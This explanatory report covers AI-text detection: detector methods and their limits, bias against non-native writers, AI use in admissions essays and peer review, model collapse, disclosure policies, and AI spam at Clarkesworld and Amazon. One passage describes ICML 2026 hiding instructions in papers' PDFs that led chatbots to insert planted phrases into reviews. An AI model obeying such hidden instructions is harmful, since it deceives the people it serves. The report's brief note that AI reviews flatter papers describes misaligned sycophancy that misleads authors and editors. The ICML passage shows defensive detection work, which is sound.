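Mitchell and colleagues divided the drop from the passage's score to the rewrites' average by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores, which made the test slightly more accurate. Suppose a passage scores −300 and its rewrites average −320, with a standard deviation of 8. The drop is 20, or 2.5 standard deviations, which suggests the model wrote the passage. If another passage scores −300 and its rewrites average −302 with the same standard deviation, the drop is 2, or 0.25 standard deviations, so a person probably wrote it. A test that used only the original scores couldn't distinguish the two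 passages.

DetectGPT needs no training examples. On news articles, its average AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the GLTR study) was 0.97 across five models, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier test of this kind. Its advantage was smaller on other kinds of text. On creative writing the averages were 0.97 and 0.96, and on Wikipedia-style passages from the largest model, DetectGPT scored only 0.79.

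DetectGPT didn't solve the teachers' problem because it works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI didn't release for ChatGPT. It also has to rewrite and score every essay about a hundred times. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduced the computation by comparing each word with alternatives at the same position instead of rewriting the whole passage.

### Non-native writers

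Early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but people writing in a second language often choose predictable words too. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

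Besides differing in native language, the two groups were presumably of different ages and answering different questions, with the TOEFL writers, whose essays came from a Chinese educational forum, likely the older group. But Liang and colleagues also tested the same essays with different wording. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent. When it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share fell from 61 to 12 percent, even though ChatGPT had now edited them. These results are strong evidence that the detectors were reacting to word choice. Liang and colleagues advised strongly against using such detectors to judge students' work.

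They also acknowledged that the study was small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already four years old. Turnitin responded that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its new minimum length. Schnell cites another early study, by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers. The two findings are compatible because it is easier to detect AI text in one kind of essay than in writing of all kinds.

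Free detectors had mixed results in the largest later test. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) got an editing company to provide 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each with a version edited by a native speaker. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on them at default settings. This table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them, that each of five detectors wrongly flagged.

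| Detector | Original manuscript | After native editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, a simple probability test | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector from 2019 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars, which compares two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing by native speakers reduced false positives for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that non-native wording wasn't the whole problem. The detectors that flagged nearly everything probably had thresholds that don't suit academic prose. Binoculars classified nearly all the human texts correctly, but that doesn't show how much AI text it would miss. Park and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial products, and one of the three researchers works for the editing company.

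In the study of admissions essays that produced the 56 percent figure given earlier, Isley and colleagues found that those products had no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or people who had submitted English-test scores. So the 61 percent figure applies to a group of detectors from early 2023 and isn't a fair estimate for a good detector in 2026, although many free ones are still unreliable. Other groups have had less attention. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI, but it also notes that nobody has shown that this writing has the low perplexity that Liang and colleagues found in non-native writing.

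### Is reliable detection possible?

The failures of 2023 raised the question of whether better engineering could fix detectors at all. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that year that it couldn't if models came to write enough like people. Their result, which Ghosal and colleagues set out in their survey, limits the AUROC of even the best possible detector:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

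TV stands for total variation distance, a measure of how much human and machine writing differ. For any set of possible texts, a machine's text has some probability of falling in the set, and so does a human's. The total variation distance is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

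The bound follows from what a detector does. It picks out a set of texts to flag. Its catch rate $t$ is the probability that a machine text is in that set, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that a human text is. The difference can't exceed the total variation distance, so

$$t \le f + TV$$

AUROC is the area under the curve of $t$ against $f$. Since $t$ also can't exceed 1, the largest possible area is the expression above.

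With a total variation distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, a little better than the 0.5 from guessing. A detector that is allowed to wrongly flag only 1 percent of human texts could then catch at most 11 percent of machine texts.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but thought the conclusion too pessimistic. Someone who suspects that a program runs a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. Each may contain only a faint trace of its origin, but the evidence adds up. In their analysis, the number of independent samples needed to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ grows as

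$$n = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{TV^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of". Halving the distance between human and machine writing therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, and a distance one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many. Ghosal and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but their formula, which is the same, shows an inverse square. That's a much milder requirement. Something else in the analysis is exponential: as samples accumulate, the total variation distance between the two whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast.

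Schnell argues that the two results don't conflict, because the first limits what a detector can infer from a given observation and the second concerns the effect of adding observations. In schools, a student usually hands in one essay, perhaps a few hundred words long, and its sentences aren't independent samples because they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues found that this kind of dependence generally increases the number of samples needed. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, a paper from March 2026, likewise concludes that wherever student writing and AI output overlap, any detector working from a single text must trade false positives against missed AI essays.

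Results from current detectors give a partial measure of how much AI and human texts overlap. The inequality above also works in reverse. If a detector catches a share $t$ of AI texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the total variation distance must be at least $t - f$. In the 2026 test described earlier, Pangram caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and flagged no human ones. For texts like those, the distance is about 0.97 or more, which puts the AUROC limit above 0.999. Mitchell and colleagues suspected in 2023 that larger models might not be harder to detect, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models.

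The impossibility result is correct, but in practice it does little to limit detection of the ordinary output of today's models. It matters more when someone has rewritten the text, which generally makes detection harder. It also matters because, as Schnell stresses, there is no single "human writing" to compare with. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write very differently, so a detector that can tell one of them from AI may fail on the other. No detector can justify complete certainty that a text is AI-generated, because a human could possibly have written the same text.

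### AI-written admissions essays

In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, 69 percent of international applicants to the master's programme and 39 percent of domestic ones had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written by 2025. GPTZero flagged about 29 percent of all essays. Pangram flagged at least one essay from 46 percent of applicants, compared with 56 percent for GPTZero. False positives can't explain much of this difference, so it probably comes mainly from essays that were heavily edited or partly AI-written.

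The essays from before ChatGPT are a good check on both products. In each of those three admissions cycles, GPTZero labelled between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of essays as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram between 0.0 and 0.1 percent. These rates apply only to the strictest labels. Both products can also label a text "mixed", meaning it contains some AI writing. If an admissions office had treated Pangram's mixed label as evidence of cheating, it would have wrongly suspected 6 to 12 percent of applicants, depending on the year.

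AI improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used it were less likely to be admitted. Before any adjustment, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission, though most of that gap came from other differences between applicants. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 characteristics, such as grades, test scores and work experience, the gap was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. It was larger, at 2.6 points per essay, when they compared essays of similar quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain some of the remaining gap.

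The programme forbade AI but didn't run a detector, so any penalty must have come from the people reading the essays. Five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Their AUC was 0.70, well above chance but far below that of a good detector. They gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality. Once their suspicion was taken into account, whether AI had actually written the essay made no clear difference to the rating. About a third of the essays they suspected were human-written according to GPTZero, so even without a detector, some applicants probably lost marks because their prose sounded like AI.

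### Warnings and university policies

A university might hope that the threat of detection will discourage students from using AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested a version of this idea with 21 volunteers. Each wrote opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse their submission, and nine didn't.

The notice didn't stop people from using the chatbot. In both groups, most writers submitted text that closely matched the chatbot's answers. The median overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 with the warning and 0.98 without. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text in 54 percent of 1,999 comparisons.

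Tabach calls this small difference statistically significant, but the calculation treats the 1,999 answers as independent, although they all concern the same 41 texts. One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two texts more than 70 percent of the time. Without that writer, the warned group's share falls to 52 percent, which wouldn't be significant even if the answers were independent. The warning also carried no penalty, unlike a university's. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a notice alone changes much, and it can't show what a real threat of punishment would do.

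Universities differ on whether to use AI detectors. The Australian National University gave its staff access to Turnitin's detector in April 2023 and switched it off on 1 January 2024, according to an update on ANU's *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin* (2023). *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* reports that text-only detectors are still common at universities in 2026, and that some universities reduce the result to a yes-or-no decision about whether AI wrote the work. Such a decision can't account for a student who used AI to plan an essay and then wrote it alone. Isley and colleagues write that many institutions have no policy on AI in admissions applications, and that others have vague rules that they enforce inconsistently. The programme they studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

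Teachers can also get evidence that detectors can't. Schnell compares detection with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. The interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer, but a detector has only the finished text. A teacher can ask the student to explain the argument or say where an example came from. Turnitin gave similar advice in 2023, telling teachers to treat a score as the start of a conversation.

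## Machine-written papers and peer reviews in science

Researchers soon faced AI-written work in their own profession. Scientists submit papers to journals and conferences, and other scientists review them before an editor decides what to publish. From late 2022, ChatGPT could write a plausible paper or review. AI researchers also worried that machine-written text on the web would spoil their training data.

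### Conference and journal rules

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI-written text within two months of ChatGPT's release. Its 2023 call for papers allowed text from a large language model only if the paper presented that text as part of an experiment. After authors asked what the ban covered, ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* explained that they could still use a model to edit or polish their own sentences.

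The organisers wanted to be cautious because they worried about plagiarism, and because nobody had settled who owned generated text or whether it counted as new work. They acknowledged that AI text was hard to detect, so they planned no automated screening. As with plagiarism, they would investigate a paper only if someone raised a significant concern about it.

Most journals allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, 2 allowed it without mandatory disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

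### Estimating AI use across a whole conference

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of a conference's review text came from AI, without judging any single review, by tracking words that models overuse. In reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "intricate" was 11.2 times as likely.

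Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use "meticulous" in 1 of every 1,000 sentences and ChatGPT uses it in 31. If the word appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a conference's reviews, ChatGPT wrote about 10 percent of the sentences, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4. But people wrote nearly a quarter of the sentences that contain the word, so finding it in a review would be poor evidence that the reviewer used ChatGPT.

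Liang and colleagues did this with all non-technical adjectives at once:

1. They collected ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT.
2. They had a language model review papers under the same instructions.
3. They measured how often each adjective appeared in human and AI sentences. From these frequencies they computed, for any sentence $x$, its probability $P(x)$ if a person wrote it and $Q(x)$ if AI did.
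4. For the reviews under study, they found the AI share $\alpha$ that made the observed sentences most probable, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

They tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares, and its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially modified.

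| Venue | Last reviews before ChatGPT | Reviews after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robotics) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | No data | 16.9% |
| 15 *Nature* portfolio journals | Near zero | No significant rise |

The true figures before ChatGPT should be about zero, so the first column also shows the size of the method's error. The increases at the machine-learning conferences are much larger than this error.

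When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, their estimate of AI text barely changed. But their method did count text as AI-generated when ChatGPT had expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose. A reviewer who used ChatGPT that way might still have formed every opinion alone, so the estimates don't show that reviewers let ChatGPT judge the papers.

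Some of the patterns suggest hurried reviewing. The estimated share of AI text was higher when a review was submitted within three days of the deadline, when the reviewer reported low confidence, and when the reviewer replied less to the paper's authors. It was also higher in reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper. Such similarity could hurt authors, who benefit when reviewers notice different things.

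### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, the company behind Pangram ran its own detectors on all submissions and reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, which it could do because ICLR publishes them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half had some AI involvement. Papers were less affected, with 9 percent of submissions containing more than 50 percent AI content.

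Pangram's maker has an interest in finding a lot of AI text, but when it ran the detector on reviews from 2022, the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so false positives are unlikely to explain the 21 percent. AI-written reviews were also longer than human ones, so if the count is right, AI wrote more than a fifth of all the review text, about twice the share that Liang and colleagues had estimated for 2024.

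Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Emi concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to the model, which tends to be flattering. That's plausible, but reviewers who put in less effort might be both more lenient and more likely to use AI.

ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but a fully generated review could break its code of ethics. In response to the complaints, ICLR used detectors only to select papers and reviews for checking by its area chairs, the researchers who supervise reviewing. It would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Authors who had used AI extensively without disclosing it, and reviewers who had posted reviews with these faults, could have their papers rejected.

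### ICML's hidden instructions

In 2026 ICML punished reviewers for using AI, and it identified them without relying on an AI-text detector. It had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Everyone under Policy A had chosen it or said they would accept either one.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) described how they caught reviewers who broke Policy A. They compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had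 only pointed out the hidden text.

The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag at least one Policy A review. They called the technique watermarking, but unlike with the watermarks described earlier, the conference marks the paper and needs no help from the model's developer.

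The method identified 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whose reviewing was tied to their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. The true number of violations was probably much higher, because the hidden instructions were publicly known for almost the whole review period and anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer could avoid detection. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80 percent of the time.

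### Screening papers at NeurIPS 2026

In 2026, NeurIPS used a detector to reject papers submitted to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on about 970 submissions and explained the results in a blog post, NeurIPS (2026).

Pangram splits a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates as more than 75 percent likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged, so a score of 100 percent doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. The chairs were surprised enough to investigate when 28.2 percent of submissions scored 100 percent, up from 8.2 percent the year before. They tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, written before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50 percent.

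The chairs then reduced the windows to about 100 words, so that a short AI passage could no longer cause Pangram to flag a long stretch of human writing. The share of submissions scoring at least 90 percent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. But three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for a trial now scored below 90 percent too.

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
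|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected without review | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several suspicious solo papers or another rejected paper | Rejected without review | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or made no statement | Rejected without review | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance | 123 |

Authors in the last group could submit a provenance record, which is evidence of how they had produced the text. NeurIPS asked for a version history showing the paper before AI edits, just after the main AI edits, and in its final form. The authors had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

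At the false-positive rate the chairs cite, below 0.1 percent, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one of 970 fully human papers. It is less certain that Pangram doesn't flag edits the rules allowed. The chairs had GPT-5.5 make such edits to ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none. With so small a sample, the true error rate for any one kind of edit could still be as high as about 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Isolated errors wouldn't push a paper over the 80 percent threshold, but an author who used the same editing prompt throughout could trigger the same error repeatedly.

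### How detectors cope with new models

The best test of such screening is *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), published in October 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts that the American journal *PNAS* had published between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 models rewrite them. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. For each rewrite, the model reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then turned the list back into a paragraph.

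Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, the version NeurIPS had used, on 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 human-written abstracts. It wrongly flagged 1 of the 5,000 abstracts, a rate of 0.02 percent, with an upper confidence limit of 0.11 percent. But it missed many of the rewrites, even though they counted a miss only when Pangram called the text fully human-written.

| Field of the original abstract | AI rewrites missed |
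|---|---|
| Health sciences | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 26.5% |

Detection depended even more on which model rewrote the text than on the field. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Newer models weren't consistently harder to detect.

To find out why detectors fail on some models, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own, setting each one to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. A detector trained on the model it was judging caught a median of 99.9 percent of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85 percent for 18 of 20 models, but only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabularies differed most from those of their predecessors. Across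 all pairs of models, the more the two vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

Detectors trained on newer models also missed nearly all the text from an older one. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. A journal therefore can't simply replace its old detector with a new one, because authors use old and new models at the same time.

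Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 models. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught at least 98.6 percent of each model's rewrites, but at least one detector flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Resetting the thresholds of the 23 detectors together brought false positives down to a similar level, but the detectors then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

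The Pangram results suggest that a flag is strong evidence that AI rewrote a paper, but a pass is weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, AI has rewritten 2,000 of them, and the error rates measured on abstracts apply. Pangram would wrongly flag about 2 of the 8,000 human papers. It would miss between 530 and 904 of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field, so they would make up 6 to 10 percent of the papers that passed. If Muse-Glimmer had rewritten all 2,000, about 1,600 would pass, so whether authors were punished would depend heavily on which model they used.

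These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97 percent catch rate that Desai and colleagues found for Pangram, though they look much worse. Desai and colleagues tested the newer Pangram 4.1 on fully AI-written texts, while this study tested version 3.3.2 on AI rewrites that kept the content of human abstracts. Abstracts also give a detector less text to work with than full papers do. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so the exact miss rates no longer describe the current product. The study also covered only one journal and no models from Anthropic or Google. Its advice to recheck detectors on both older and new models after every major model release doesn't depend on the exact rates.

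### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output, which they called model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare features of the original data. Later, its output has little variety and barely resembles that data.

A small example shows how the rare features disappear. Suppose 1 of 1,000 human texts mentions a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of mentioning the disease. The chance that none does is

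$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, no later model is trained on any text that mentions the disease. Mentions that survive the first round can still disappear in a later one. The chance that they have all disappeared is about 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten. A topic in 50 of the 1,000 texts would almost certainly survive the first round. Real models also make learning errors, which can add to this loss.

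Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over successive generations, training each generation on text produced by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance dropped only slightly. They concluded that developers needed to preserve human data and distinguish it from AI text, which could give an advantage to companies that had collected web text before ChatGPT.

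In that experiment, new AI text replaced all or most of the old data, but on the real web, old human text usually stays available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations by training series of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when the output was added to the original stories. In the example above, adding the new texts to the old ones would make mentions of the disease rarer, but they could never disappear.

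They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model has error $E$, the error after $n$ generations of replacement is $nE$, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the one before, and

$$\text{error} \le E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image model, whose error still rose slowly. Later theoretical results are also mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero, but also constructs cases where collapse is fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work suggesting that accumulation only delays the problem and that each generation may need fresh human data. The survey *Reviewing Model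 Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that total collapse could take trillions of generations in Shumailov and colleagues' simplest setting. Rare topics can disappear much sooner, as the disease example shows. The evidence suggests that developers who keep their human data can avoid the worst outcomes without a perfect detector. Detection is more useful for finding new human text, since old archives don't cover recent events.

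### Disclosure instead of detection

Most journals allow some AI writing, so an editor can't determine from a detector's result whether an author broke the rules. The result also doesn't show whether AI proposed the hypothesis or analysed the data. If the author is honest, the editor can learn both from a disclosure statement.

Zhou and Soulière, who then worked for the publishers Wiley and Frontiers, argued for disclosure after a 2025 forum of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. They recommended that editors who suspect undisclosed AI use ask the authors about it in a neutral tone and not reject a paper on suspicion alone. If the authors can't resolve the concern, the editor may reject the paper. They advised treating a detector's result as a hint and also checking for signs such as fake references.

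In the largest study of AI disclosure, He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1 percent, disclosed AI writing help in their methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose to 0.43 percent in early 2025. Using a method like Liang and colleagues', He and Bu calculated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. That ratio is rough, because the method estimates AI text across a whole collection and can't identify individual papers. Some authors may also have used AI only for polishing, which not every journal requires them to report.

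AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu suggest that policies may still encourage disclosure. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with policies, but about 70 percent of the journals had policies, so that is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference. Some policies may also have been too new to have an effect.

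Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps academics publish, gave several reasons why authors don't disclose their use of AI in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Authors fear that one reviewer who dislikes AI will get their paper rejected. They also find the rules unclear and the paperwork burdensome, and they know that journals rarely check. Staiman's company was getting more requests to remove signs of AI from manuscripts. Staiman opposed buying detectors, arguing that they are unreliable and that using them implies AI writing is forbidden, which encourages authors to hide it.

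Authors disclose AI use much more often at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements about AI use in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40 percent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. Both conferences had disclosure policies, and ICLR threatened to reject papers that hid extensive AI use. Computer scientists may also be more open about AI than other researchers, so the policies may not fully explain the higher rates.

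Many of these statements reveal little. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists what authors should disclose. The respondents cared most about the use of AI to propose hypotheses, develop theories or generate data, especially with little human supervision, and they consistently expected authors to take responsibility for the result. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. Responsibility wasn't mentioned in 77 percent of the ICLR statements and 98 percent of the EMNLP ones. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had disclosure rules, but most of these followed policies from professional societies that didn't specify what details to include. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a standard template and rules that make disclosure mandatory for some research tasks and optional for others.

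## AI submissions and books that flooded magazines and online shops

Fiction magazines began receiving machine-written submissions at about the same time as schools and conferences did, but had less money to deal with them. The best-known case is *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine that Neil Clarke founded in 2006. It pays 12 cents a word and is one of the few paying magazines that consider stories from unknown writers all year. On 20 February 2023, Clarke stopped accepting submissions.

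### Clarkesworld

Before ChatGPT, Clarke caught about 10 fake submissions a month, nearly all of them plagiarised. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) quotes a reader who estimated about 50 for December 2022 from a graph Clarke had published. Newser reported about 120 for January and more than 500 for the first 20 days of February. Clarkesworld usually got about 1,100 submissions a month in total. In a few weeks that February, it received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, according to a *New York Times* interview quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*.

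Most of the senders wanted easy money and had little interest in writing. Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, described them as pursuing a "side hustle", and The Guardian's *Sci-fi publisher Clarkesworld halts pitches amid deluge of AI-generated stories* (2023) traced the surge to influencers who promoted get-rich-quick schemes using AI. At 12 cents a word, a 4,000-word story would earn $480. Other editors told Clarke they had the same problem. It was worst at well-known magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, because promoters of the schemes recommended them.

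The stories were bad. Clarke summarised a typical one in RealClearBooks' *Drowning in Slop* (2024): around 2250 the environment is collapsing, and only three scientists can save humanity. Each scientist gets a paragraph of description. The story then skips the main part of the plot and ends with the problem solved and everyone celebrating.

Clarke told Quartz that he had tried the available detectors and found them easy to evade. He also objected that they missed machine-written text and flagged human writing, that no short-fiction magazine could afford to run one on every submission, and that one company sold both a detector and a tool for avoiding detection. Given its error rates, OpenAI's January classifier would have missed 370 of February's 500 machine-written stories, and about a third of its flags would have been wrong.

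In an announcement quoted in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), Clarke said a submission fee would exclude too many legitimate authors. Magazines could also accept work only from authors they knew, or block countries that sent a lot of spam, but he worried that this would shut out new and international writers, whom he most wanted to reach. He had noticed regional patterns in the spam but kept them private because people could use them against honest authors.

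Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with a different process. The magazine received 14,805 stories in 2025, excluding those that led to bans, according to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026). An automated check he wrote now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain that the work is generated or plagiarised. If he is only 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer checks in future. Wrongly diverted stories go back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them.

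This makes false positives much less harmful than they are in a university. An honest author whose story ends up in the wrong queue waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer for an answer, and nobody accuses them of anything. The check can therefore flag stories on weaker evidence than a detector whose result leads to punishment. Clarke says that the system has withstood surges much worse than the one in 2023. In June 2024, about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories arriving each month were AI-generated, according to Post Alley (2024).

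The system depends on one editor doing a lot of extra work, and the material is getting harder to judge. Submissions rose by roughly 130 a month in 2025. Clarke also saw more stories that he suspected, but couldn't be sure, had been written or translated with AI help. The first waves were fully generated and came mostly from outside the United States. Partly generated stories are becoming more common, and the US is now the main source. None of the suspicious stories from 2025 came close to publication. Clarke told Marketplace that editors would end up like people who fight email spam or credit card fraud, who never win but learn to live with the problem.

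### Amazon's rules for self-publishers

*Clarkesworld* can reject almost everything it receives, but Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), has no editor to choose which books go on sale. In September 2023, Amazon introduced two rules for KDP users, one on disclosure and one on volume.

Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon's disclosure rule requires self-publishers to "inform us of AI-generated content", meaning text, images or translations. Text that a model wrote counts as AI-generated even if a person then edited it heavily. Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI only to improve it don't have to report anything. Amazon collects the answer but doesn't require publishers to tell readers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the current page and finds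 the same wording since 20 September 2023. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, but anyone can check the archived pages.

Amazon's upload limit has become much stricter. In 2023 Amazon said it hadn't seen a spike in new titles and was lowering the limit "to help protect against abuse", according to Publishers Weekly. It has since cut the limit twice, with the latest cut taking effect on 21 September 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*).

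| In force from | Limit on new titles | Most e-books possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3 a day | 1,095 |
| 2025 | 10 a week | 520 |
| 21 September 2026 | 2 per format a week | 104 |

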